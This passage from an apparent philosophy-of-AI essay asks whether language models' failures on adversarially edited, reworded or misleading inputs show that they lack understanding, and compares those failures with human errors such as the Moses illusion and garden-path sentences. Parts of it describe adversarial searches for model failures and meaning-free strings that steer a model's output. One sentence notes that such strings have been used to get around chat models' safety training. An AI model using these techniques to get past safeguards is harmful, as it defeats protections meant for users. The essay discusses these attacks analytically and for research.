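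Now suppose the question is full of typos, and even a model with a good grasp of English would fail it 80% of the time because of how the tokeniser splits misspelt words. After the same failure, the probability that the model has a good grasp of English is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.45), or 0.47, so we have learned almost nothing about its understanding.

A search for the worst case has a similar effect. If a model that understands still fails on 2% of edited questions, and its failures are independent, an attacker who tries 100 edits has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. A model without understanding would be almost certain to fail at least once. Finding one failure lowers the probability that the model understands from 0.5 to only about 0.46. The failure rate is much more informative, since 2 failures in 100 edits suggest a very different model from 40 in 100. Premise 2 leaves out this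 rate because it requires only that some failure exists.

Successes are also evidence about whether a model understands, but a collection of adversarial examples leaves them out. With the original numbers, a model that understands passes the test 70% of the time and one that doesn't passes 10% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the model understands from 0.5 to 0.875.

### Competence and performance

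A student can fail an exam on a subject they know well because they are nervous, or pass one on a subject they don't know by cheating. Since Chomsky, linguists have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions, so they can apply the distinction without assuming that a model knows anything.

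Some complain that researchers ask whether a shortcut explains a model's success but seldom ask whether something other than incompetence explains its failure. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a related double standard, in which critics expect near-perfect scores from models while overlooking people's mistakes.

A test sometimes requires abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to grammar by asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Hu and Frank in which comparing probabilities often gave better results, apparently because answering a question about grammar takes an additional skill. Similarly, failing to count the letters in "strawberry" doesn't necessarily show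 that a model lacks the concept of a strawberry. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare this failure to a problem of perception, because the model receives tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry" instead of letters.

It isn't always easy to tell which demands are extra. Webb and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" (MNQ), and the models did as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that the "next" letter depended on the new order. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

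Too little computation can also cause a failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the user allows. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks into jars to make lamps and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars" as the answer, and after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Anyone who stopped the model early would have concluded that it couldn't work out which object was too big.

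A model may even have the right procedure but fail because another process overrides it. In small transformers trained on a kind of arithmetic, a general method for finding the answer coexisted for a while with memorised answers that interfered with it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that, similarly, conflicting knowledge about the world can override a circuit in language models that handles syllogisms regardless of their subject. Such interference could explain why the models that had best memorised a riddle were the most likely to miss a change to it.

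This defence can become too easy, because almost any system would succeed under ideal enough conditions. Someone who blames a failure on an extra demand should be able to remove that demand and get the right answer. The glow-stick example meets that standard. If Webb and colleagues are right about counting, a model that can count with a tool should solve the shuffled puzzles. If it still fails, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

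BERT's score of zero on the pairs in which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen swapped subject and object is harder to excuse. The sentences were short and correctly spelt, the task required no counting, and a reader who used the grammar would hardly ever make that mistake. Further training showed that the network could learn to use grammar for this task, but the version that scored zero didn't use it.

### Which capacity the failure counts against

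Whether that result shows that BERT "lacks understanding" depends on how specifically we define understanding. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without feelings has no beliefs. But even a chess computer has beliefs if a belief is only a state that leads a system to assert things or choose between actions.

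Whether a system understands a language also depends on how understanding is defined. On a strict definition, a system understands English only if it recognises the same meaning in almost any wording that a competent adult would follow. Many of the failures in the experiments above would then show that the system does not understand English. On a looser definition, a system understands English if changes in meaning usually change its answers in the right way, even if it makes errors a few per cent of the time.

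*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) concludes that models lack a key component of robust, human-like understanding. Models scored highly on tests of coreference, which require identifying which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, but they were conceptually inconsistent in ways that a person would not be. The conclusion is suitably limited, since a model could lack that component and still understand many sentences.

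The robustness argument works best for narrow capacities. BERT's score of zero is excellent evidence that it wasn't using the difference between subject and object when it classified entailment. It is weaker evidence that BERT couldn't represent the difference, and weaker still that BERT had no grasp of what the word "judge" means, since the test didn't vary the word's meaning.

Defining the capacity also means deciding how new a test has to be. If a model has seen a problem in training, a correct answer may come from memory. But Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that changing only the names may leave the problem familiar enough for memory to help. They add that people's scores also depend on their familiarity with a task, so a critic needs a standard of novelty that doesn't disqualify human successes too.

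### Lobina's argument from gibberish

Lobina's argument doesn't require the model to make a mistake. It starts from strings that look meaningless to people but reliably lead a model to a particular answer. In steps, it runs:

1. Some strings with no linguistic meaning steer a model's output, much as sentences do.
2. The model processes those strings and ordinary sentences by the same computation on lists of numbers.
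3. Meaning can't explain the effect of a string that has none.
4. So meaning plays no part in how the model processes sentences either.

Premise 1 is less secure than it seems, because many of the strings contain recognisable words or parts of words, such as "aerate soil". Even if some strings are meaningless, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process that normally responds to one thing can also be set off accidentally by another. For example, a person who sees a face in a cloud uses the same visual system that recognises friends. There is no face in the cloud to explain that experience, but a friend's face still explains why the person recognises the friend.

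The phrase "the same computation" also has two readings. It could mean that the model multiplies and adds numbers in both cases. Premise 2 is then true of every input, including a correctly solved equation, so it doesn't help identify which inputs the model handles by their meaning. The phrase could also mean that a meaningless string and a sentence activate the same internal features in the same way. Premise 2 is then an interesting claim, but matching outputs don't establish it, because two different processes can produce the same answer. Even proof that the features matched would not show what those features normally respond to.

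People have also used unreadable strings to get around the safety training of chat models. This confirms that such strings can have strong effects, but it does not show that readable instructions work regardless of their meaning.

Lobina would need evidence about sentences, such as cases where a model responds to a change in wording but not to a change in meaning. Experiments on overstability test for such cases and have found them in some models and on some tasks. But the conclusion then rests on those experiments rather than on the gibberish.

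### From "computed on numbers" to "not about anything"

Many people besides Lobina infer what a system can't do from how it works. In one version, they argue that because developers train language models to predict the next token, the models only predict tokens and so can't reason or do anything else sophisticated. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It ignores later training, which adjusts the model for other purposes, and it treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. An earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), applies the same name to arguments that models perform only statistical calculations or linear algebra. According to the survey, such arguments are valid only with evidence that a system of that kind inherently can't have the ability in question.

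The same step would rule out human understanding. A person's reply to a question can be described as events in neurons, none of which is about the question in any obvious way. Most people accept that this description is compatible with saying that the person replied because they understood the question. The two descriptions are at different levels and explain different things.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) shows what a lower-level explanation can leave out. If one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why only one of them can tell you how to whisk an egg. To explain that, we have to say something about what each has learned.

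They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when its makers sold it as one and redesigned it for play. WD-40 is still a water displacer, on their account, because its makers never reworked it as a lubricant, even though many people use it as one. Chat models resemble Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions well. This is a good reason to call them question-answering systems, but developers can optimise a system to answer questions without giving it any understanding, as the builders of automated telephone menus have done for years.

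*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that a deployed system can have abilities that its token predictor lacks on its own. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test, compared with at most 0.44 for models without such tools. This is good evidence against the idea that the training objective limits what a system can do. It is less relevant to meaning, because the databases may supply most of what the model was missing.

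Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that language models understand anything. A spam filter also works on numbers, and someone could defend it equally well by replying "so does the brain." Exposing the fallacy only means that we have to examine what a particular system has learned, which the words "just statistics" don't describe.

### Whether statistics make meaning superfluous

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, offers a more careful argument, which avoids the fallacy:

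1. A system understands meaning only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain why it behaves as it does.
2. People use words systematically, so statistics about which words occur together correlate strongly with what the words mean. A system sensitive only to those statistics would therefore produce text that looks meaningful.
3. This explanation is simpler than one that also credits the system with sensitivity to meaning.
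4. So, without further evidence, we should conclude that the system doesn't understand meaning.

Titus accepts that a system could satisfy premise 1 even if, strictly speaking, only formal properties such as vectors drive its behaviour. The question is which explanation of the behaviour is better. In one of her examples, Linda is a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Three older systems that represent words as vectors appeared to make the same error, because their vector for the description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". Titus explains this by pointing out that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", without assuming that the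 systems have any grasp of feminism.

Titus cites failures as supporting evidence for this argument. She notes that many model-written summaries are poor, and that the image generator DALL-E 2 failed ten times to draw a ball, a pyramid, a car and a toaster in the requested arrangement. She thinks the statistical explanation accounts for such failures better. But her argument rests on a simpler explanation being available, so a model that passed every robustness test wouldn't by itself refute it.

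Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that an explanation that leaves out mental abilities makes one that includes them superfluous only if the two compete and the first is better overall. Two explanations compete when accepting one means rejecting the other, and often these don't. For example, to predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model can learn to draw the inference, and the inference is real even though the model learned to draw it by predicting words.

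Titus explicitly denies that the system is sensitive to meaning, so this explanation does compete. But the scope of "statistics" is unclear. If it covers only which words tend to occur near each other, the hypothesis is simple and testable, and it suits the vector systems in the Linda example. However, it can't explain how a model distinguishes two sentences with the same words, such as "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor". Titus's definition is broader and includes the probability that a given word comes next. The best predictions of the next word in a story may depend on who is where and who knows what, so a system that tracked this would still count as tracking statistics. On that reading, the hypothesis can explain almost any behaviour, but it no longer gives a reason to deny that the system is sensitive to meaning.

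Titus is not convinced that training on human feedback has made models sensitive to meaning. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, gave truthful answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on one test, but nearly all the gain came from evasive replies such as "I have no comment". OpenAI acknowledged that this stage of ChatGPT's training had no source of truth. Titus's assessment was fair for the models of 2022. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models with rewards for answers that a program can check, mainly in formal subjects such as mathematics. Training in those subjects does have a source of truth, and anyone who argues from word statistics has to explain what the model learns from it.

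Titus says that to change her mind, researchers would have to intervene on a model's internal states and show that an explanation based on meaning predicts the effects better than one based on word statistics. Her claim is therefore open to evidence, although a model's good behaviour alone would not be enough to change her mind.

### Predicting where the failures fall

An explanation that makes no predictions isn't the best one, even if it is the simplest. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues object that explaining a model's answers by saying "it predicts the next token" fits right and wrong answers equally well. By contrast, the hypothesis that a model can reason about people's beliefs implies that it will succeed on new tests of that ability.

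The sceptics' best answer is an explanation that does make predictions. If a model relies on shallow patterns, it should succeed where the pattern and the meaning agree and fail where they differ. Before testing BERT, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen used word overlap to predict which half of the test it would fail, and they were right. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that shallow pattern matching predicts such failures, but they point out that it is a separate hypothesis that doesn't follow from how developers train language models.

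*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tries to connect the two by explaining a model's behaviour from its training task, the text it trained on and its architecture, because a system adapted to a new purpose can keep traces of the old one. Researchers can use an account like this to predict where to look for errors, for example where the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. Fodor describes another good case, in which Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on logic problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems generated by the same procedure but fell close to chance on harder problems from a slightly different procedure, though people would notice no overall difference between the two sets. The researchers also identified statistical quirks in the training problems that BERT had exploited. The hypothesis that BERT had learned logic would not have predicted these results.

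The robustness argument gets most of its force from predictions like these, because the failures they predict are likely if the sceptic is right and unlikely if the model understands. The predictions have been less successful with recent models. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang caused errors with invented words, different models failed on different questions, and most of the errors on MMLU-Pro were mistakes in carrying out a suitable method. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that four models of varying ability all coped well with surface changes but did badly when instructions conflicted or a question had an impossible premise. If the models were simply matching surface wording, rewording should have caused them trouble, and it mostly did not. But their failure to notice that a question makes no sense fits a sceptical account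 rather well, as do the results on the altered riddles.

Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who holds that models succeed on tasks similar enough to their training examples and become unreliable elsewhere. This view fits many of the results, old and new. But testing it requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded. Otherwise, the sceptic can explain any success or failure by deciding afterwards how similar the task was to the training examples.

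### Mathematical proofs and ordinary words

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof that the program Lean had checked. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), uses a core algorithm that a Claude model found with no human input.

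These results answer several of the doubts that Fodor raised in early 2025. Fodor suspected that models had seen benchmark problems in training, but this problem was open, so there was no published solution to memorise. Fodor also objected that FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, checks only the final number, whereas a proof checker examines every step of the reasoning. Fodor thought that reasoning models combined memorised steps without learning the structure of a problem, but it is hard to see how a system that had not learned the structure of 3-SAT could have found an algorithm that many researchers had assumed could not exist.

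These proofs don't answer Fodor's other objection. People need intelligence to prove theorems and play chess, but computers have done both for decades without any general intelligence. Lean checks every inference in a proof, and nobody thinks it understands what a variable is. The comparison isn't perfect, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and engineers built chess programs only to play chess. But success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail variations on the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

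To write such a proof, a model has to use terms like "clause" and "satisfiable" according to their definitions throughout a long argument. If understanding a word means drawing the right inferences with it, the proofs are strong evidence that the model understands these particular terms. The proofs provide little evidence if understanding also requires a connection to things in the world, because the terms stand for abstract objects.

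Mathematical terms are also unusual because their definitions settle nearly every question about their use. A reader can't tell from definitions alone that "a good name for a film so deliberately obtuse" is a complaint about the film. A model has to infer this from the rest of the sentence and from some idea of what people want from films, and a proof about 3-SAT doesn't test its ability to use either.

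## How people fail on comparable sentences

The robustness argument assumes that a system that understands the words in a question will usually answer it correctly. People are a good test of that assumption because they understand their own language but misread certain short sentences in predictable ways. Their error rates give a rough idea of how often a system can understand a question and still get it wrong.

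### A wrong name that most people miss

In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates two decades of experiments with such questions. Erickson and Mattson's participants missed the wrong word in 52.3% of cases when answering questions and 26.5% when judging statements true or false. The researchers also checked that participants knew the relevant facts.

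Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, point out that the illusion survives when experimenters warn people about distorted questions or ask them to look for errors. In experiments from 1991 that Büttner lists, people told to take every question literally still missed the wrong word about a third of the time. These results suggest that people aren't always noticing the mistake and politely answering the question they think the speaker meant, an explanation that could also be used to defend models that give the original answer to an altered riddle.

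Song and Schwarz favour the explanation that people check a question only roughly against what they know. Moses and Noah both appear in the Old Testament, and both received commands from God involving water, so "Moses" fits well enough. If the question names Nixon instead, the illusion disappears. Similarly, Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, note that readers often accept a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, then later show that they know it is the Pacific.

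Song and Schwarz also found that changing the font can change people's answers. They warned 32 students that some questions might have no correct answer, then asked the Moses question in a clear black font or a harder-to-read grey script. In the clear font, 15 of 17 students wrongly answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 in the script. The script apparently made students more careful, but it also made them doubt correct answers. Asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, 88% answered Switzerland in the clear font and 53% in the script. This drop is oversensitivity in people, since the font doesn't change the question. However, the groups were small, and in a second experiment with 60 students, 63% answered Switzerland in the clear font and 50% in the script, a difference that could be chance.

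Misspellings affect people too, mostly by slowing their reading. In 2006, Keith Rayner and colleagues found that swapping letters inside words slowed readers by about a tenth, and swapping them at the beginning slowed readers by about a third. A reader can spend longer on a misspelled word, whereas a language model that answers immediately does the same amount of computation for every token.

### Sentences that lead readers astray

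A garden-path sentence leads readers to a first interpretation that the rest of the sentence rules out. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", readers first take the dog to be what the boy washed, but "barked" needs a subject, so the boy must have washed himself. Christianson and colleagues found in 2001 that readers often keep the first interpretation alongside the correct one. When later researchers asked people to paraphrase such sentences, some wrote that the boy washed the dog and the dog barked. Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues call the result a "good-enough" representation, which serves most purposes but doesn't match the sentence exactly.

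Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested people on Christianson's sentences and some new ones, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Each word appeared for 400 milliseconds, and people then had five seconds to answer one question. They scored 95.4% on simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, but 37.0% on questions about the tempting misreading, such as whether the man hunted the deer.

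Some of those answers are not real mistakes. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence leaves open whether the man hunted the deer, but they count "yes" as wrong. People also tended to say "yes" for "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no garden path. Plausibility affected their answers more than grammar did. The garden path did have a large effect in the sentences about washing, which are better evidence because "the boy washed" normally means that he washed himself.

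"No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which the psychologists Wason and Reich made famous in 1979, is harder to read correctly. Nearly everyone takes it to mean that we should never ignore a head injury. But "No dog is too small to be walked" means that one can walk every dog, however small. By the same grammar, the sentence about head injuries means that one can ignore every head injury, however trivial. Readers apparently replace the literal meaning with a more sensible one.

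### People and models on the same questions

In a larger study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), the same group tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. The table gives an example of each kind and the percentage of correct answers from people and from GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort.

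| Sentence and question | Answer counted as correct | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13.3 | 32 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | No | 18.5 | 45 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 29.7 | 45 | 92 |
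| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | No | 41.7 | 65 | 94 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28.0 | 83 | 82 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32.3 | 98 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 36.9 | 100 | 99 |

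GPT-5 did better than people on every kind of sentence, but with low effort it got more than half of the garden-path questions (the first four rows) wrong. The kinds of sentence that were hard for people tended to be hard for larger models too. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the rank correlation with people across the seven kinds was 0.93, where 1 means the same order of difficulty.

The human scores understate how well people do when they can see the whole sentence. Each word disappeared after less than half a second, and an answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong. Anyone who could reread the sentence about the banker and the barber would presumably score much higher than 36.9%. The models had the whole sentence and worked examples. Some of the scoring is also doubtful, because a person who says that you can't ignore head injuries may be giving sound medical advice instead of reporting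 what the sentence says.

A standard language model computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. Its vectors for "hunted the deer" are therefore the same whether or not "ran" comes next, and any correction has to happen in later tokens. This makes models' errors on garden paths less surprising than Amouyal and colleagues suggest when they say that nothing forces models to read one word at a time. Reasoning gives the model many more tokens to correct a misreading, which may be why high effort raised GPT-5's average on garden paths from 47% to 89%.

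Several models handled nested sentences, such as the one about the man, the teacher and the student, differently when they could reason first. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters gained 61 percentage points on those sentences, but the smallest Qwen model lost 27, so the benefit depends on whether a model can use the extra time. These results contradict a premise of *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), which argues that models lack the gap between competence and performance found in people because more time or memory would not change how they handle such sentences.

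People and language models also both seem to struggle with sentences like "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did". It sounds fine at first but makes no sense, because it compares a number of girls with one boy. People read such sentences more slowly than similar ones that do make sense, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote far longer chains of reasoning about them.

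### Escaping an illusion without understanding the sentence

A model can also avoid a human mistake for the wrong reason. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) measured the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 assigned to three kinds of misleading sentence. A model fooled by the head-injury sentence should assign it a higher probability than a plainly odd one such as "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored". On one of two measures, RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed this effect, while BERT and GPT-2 showed it on neither.

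When the researchers added another negation ("too trivial to *not* be ignored"), all four models preferred the implausible versions to the plausible ones. They evidently had trouble with the negations, so the earlier result doesn't show that BERT and GPT-2 read the sentence literally.

The models also made errors that people don't make. "Ever" normally needs a negative word that applies to it, as in "No hunter will ever shoot a bear". In "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear", the "no" doesn't apply to "ever", but people reading quickly often accept the sentence. They don't accept it when the misplaced negative is "never" instead of "no". All four models still made the error with "never" on at least one measure, as though any earlier negative word were enough.

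In 2020, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues made small changes to Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, by substituting synonyms or changing the gender or number of the nouns. These changes affected models more than people.

### Letting two models find each other's mistakes

Linguists found most of these illusions by intuition, which may miss errors that no person would think of. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) searched for such errors automatically in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They looked for pairs of eight-word sentences where two models disagreed about which sentence was more likely, then asked people to choose. If two models disagree, at least one must differ from people, so no one has to certify in advance that an edit preserves meaning.

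To create new sentences, they started from a natural sentence $n$ and replaced words to make the result $s$ as improbable as possible for model $A$, without making it less probable than $n$ for model $B$:

$$\min_{s}\; \log p_A(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p_B(s) \ge \log p_B(n)$$

The search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". GPT-2 assigned the new sentence a low probability, but ELECTRA, another transformer, assigned it a probability at least as high as the original's.

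The 100 participants judged which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On randomly chosen pairs of natural sentences, the nine models predicted people's choices about equally well, and even a table of two-word frequencies did well. On pairs designed to make the models disagree, GPT-2 predicted people's choices best overall. But it still gave a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant", while all ten people who saw that pair chose the second sentence.

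In a harder test, people compared a natural sentence with an altered version to which a model gave at least as high a probability. For every model, people usually preferred the natural sentence. None of the nine models is newer than 2020, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The task also measures which sentences people expect to see, and people can understand a sentence without expecting it. Still, people seem unlikely to rate "rattles an an antelope" as highly as natural text.

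### Equal instructions, time and practice

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which give people and machines similar instructions, examples and opportunities to answer. The aim is to distinguish a lack of ability from obstacles that hide an ability.

Test conditions can change whether people or language models do better. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat models at matching subjects with verbs in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

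The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the double standard that overlooks people's mistakes "anthropofabulation". *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics have examined machine scores closely but paid very little attention to how researchers select and score human performances.

Some studies now match the conditions more closely. In *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026), 120 people and several models received identical instructions and rated the same 90 sentences on the same scale. Other conditions still differ, since no obvious number of reasoning tokens corresponds to five seconds of human thought, and no person has practised on trillions of words. Varying the conditions to see which errors remain is more informative than trying to equalise them. GPT-5's garden-path errors mostly disappeared with more reasoning, so they are poor evidence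 of a missing ability.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People usually correct their mistake when someone points out the trick. When they are told that the question said Moses, they see the error at once because they already knew that Noah built the ark. This difference between people and models is easy to exaggerate, since a general warning doesn't stop people from making the mistake, and GPT-5 corrected many of its misreadings without a hint. A direct test would give people and models the same hint after a wrong answer and count how many of each corrected it.

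Nobody can run a gradient search on a reader. An attacker can copy a model, try thousands of edits and reset it after each one, whereas a person remembers the previous attempt. Psychologists found the human illusions by hand, so the known ones may be a small sample of what a systematic search would reveal. Vision research gives some reason to think so. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool neural networks and found that the changes also misled people who saw each image very briefly. A 2023 study also found that such changes bias people's choices. The effects are much weaker in people than in machines.

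Other model errors have no known human counterpart. For example, putting quotation marks around a question can reduce a model to guessing, and a string of half-words from several languages can make it explain how stars form. Some of these errors come from tokenisation or output format and have little to do with meaning. Comparing them to human illusions doesn't help explain them.

### What a shared mistake excuses

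The robustness argument depends most on how likely a system is to fail a question even though it understands the words, and human error rates can supply that number. When Song and Schwarz printed the Moses question in a clear font, 88% of students failed it. If a model that understands English would fail it just as often, then failing it is almost no evidence that a model doesn't understand English.

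This reasoning works only if the model faces the same obstacles as people. Errors by people who saw each word for 400 milliseconds don't excuse a model's errors on nested sentences, because the model doesn't lose the earlier words. Illusions also don't excuse errors on sentences that people find easy, such as most of the altered riddles.

Making the same errors as people isn't evidence that a model understands language either. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that models reach human levels on many language tasks by processing language very differently from people. A model could learn from human writing that people take head injuries seriously, and misread the sentence for that reason without working out its grammar.

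People's answers to the Moses question seem to come from a loose association too, and nobody concludes that they don't know who Moses was. Psychologists rule out ignorance by asking separately who took the animals onto the ark. Researchers can ask the same question of a model that has answered "two". If it replies "Noah", it had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, as people do. If it replies "Moses", the illusion doesn't explain its error.

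## What different theories of meaning make of the same failure

Suppose someone asks a language model "Which river flows through Paris?" and it answers "the Seine". They then ask "Paris stands on the banks of which river?" and it answers "the Loire". This example is invented, but many failures in the experiments above have the same form. The rewording doesn't change the correct answer, but the model gets only one version right.

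Whether this failure is evidence that the model's words lack meaning depends on what gives words meaning, which philosophers disagree about. On some theories, the model's word "Paris" refers to the city, and on another it refers to nothing, whether or not the model's answer is right.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs that each match an expression $e$ with a communicative intent $i$, which is what a speaker uses the expression to get across. To understand an expression is to work out the intent from the form. Their argument runs:

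1. To learn meaning, a system has to learn which intents go with which expressions.
2. Text contains the expressions, but not the intents or the things in the world that they concern.
3. So a system that learns from text alone has no way to learn meaning.

In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person asks how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words "coconut" or "stick" with the things they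 refer to.

The octopus argument has no premise about mistakes, though the catapult and the bear make it look like an argument from failure. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell the story so that the people may never notice the switch, and the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing in themselves. The argument would therefore be just as strong without adversarial examples, and the answer "the Loire" doesn't strengthen it.

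Bender and Koller also predicted failures. They expected that a system trained on text would eventually use language differently from someone who knows what the words are about. Their catapult example was a poor choice because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, the models of 2023 often gave plausible answers to such questions. But their argument does not depend on the prediction.

The conclusion applies only to systems trained on form alone. Many current models also learn from pictures, and developers train chat models on people's judgements of the models' answers. The octopus example doesn't show whether these sources supply what text lacks.

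### What text alone can teach

The octopus learns from one pair of people. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, ask what would happen if it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for 20 years. It would have read a great deal about bears and sticks and could probably give useful advice, though it still couldn't recognise a bear. This is a good reply to the prediction that the octopus would fail, but it doesn't answer the second premise, because more text is still only text.

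Anders Søgaard challenges that premise more directly. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) explain in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Søgaard argued in 2022 that language models represent meanings because the arrangement of their vectors is nearly isomorphic to the arrangement of things in the physical world and in perception. Two arrangements are isomorphic if their points can be matched one to one so that the relations between points stay the same. If the vectors for Paris, Lyon and Marseille are spaced like the cities themselves, the model has learned where the cities are relative to one another.

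Two studies provide evidence for such correspondences. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues that estimated the coordinates of cities and countries from language models' vectors. Every model did better than chance, and larger models were more accurate. Søgaard and two colleagues later compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images, and found that a simple linear formula could translate between their vectors.

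A correspondence of this kind isn't enough to make a vector about a city, because such correspondences are too easy to find. Three evenly spaced vectors correspond to three evenly spaced cities, but they correspond equally well to three evenly spaced stations on a railway line. A formula that gives roughly the right position for hundreds of new cities is much harder to get by luck, so the results show that text teaches models some geography. But the dots on a printed map have the same layout as the cities, so the layout alone can't determine whether the vectors represent the cities or the dots.

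In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues mathematically studied the limits of learning from text. They imagined a learner that can find out whether two expressions are equal, much as a line of computer code can assert that $x$ equals $y$. The learner must give two expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same meaning. If every expression keeps its meaning wherever it occurs, the learner can do this by representing each expression by the first one, in a fixed order, that equals it. For example, it might represent "4", "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" all by "4". But if an expression's meaning can depend on its context, as a variable's does, there are languages for which no program can do this task.

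The positive result is more relevant here. A learner of this kind would treat the two questions about Paris as the same and would never be misled by a rewording. It could do so without connecting the word "Paris" to the city, so complete robustness to paraphrase wouldn't satisfy Bender and Koller. The negative result concerns perfect performance in every case, which people don't achieve either, so it is less worrying than it sounds.

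According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Reference through the history of a word

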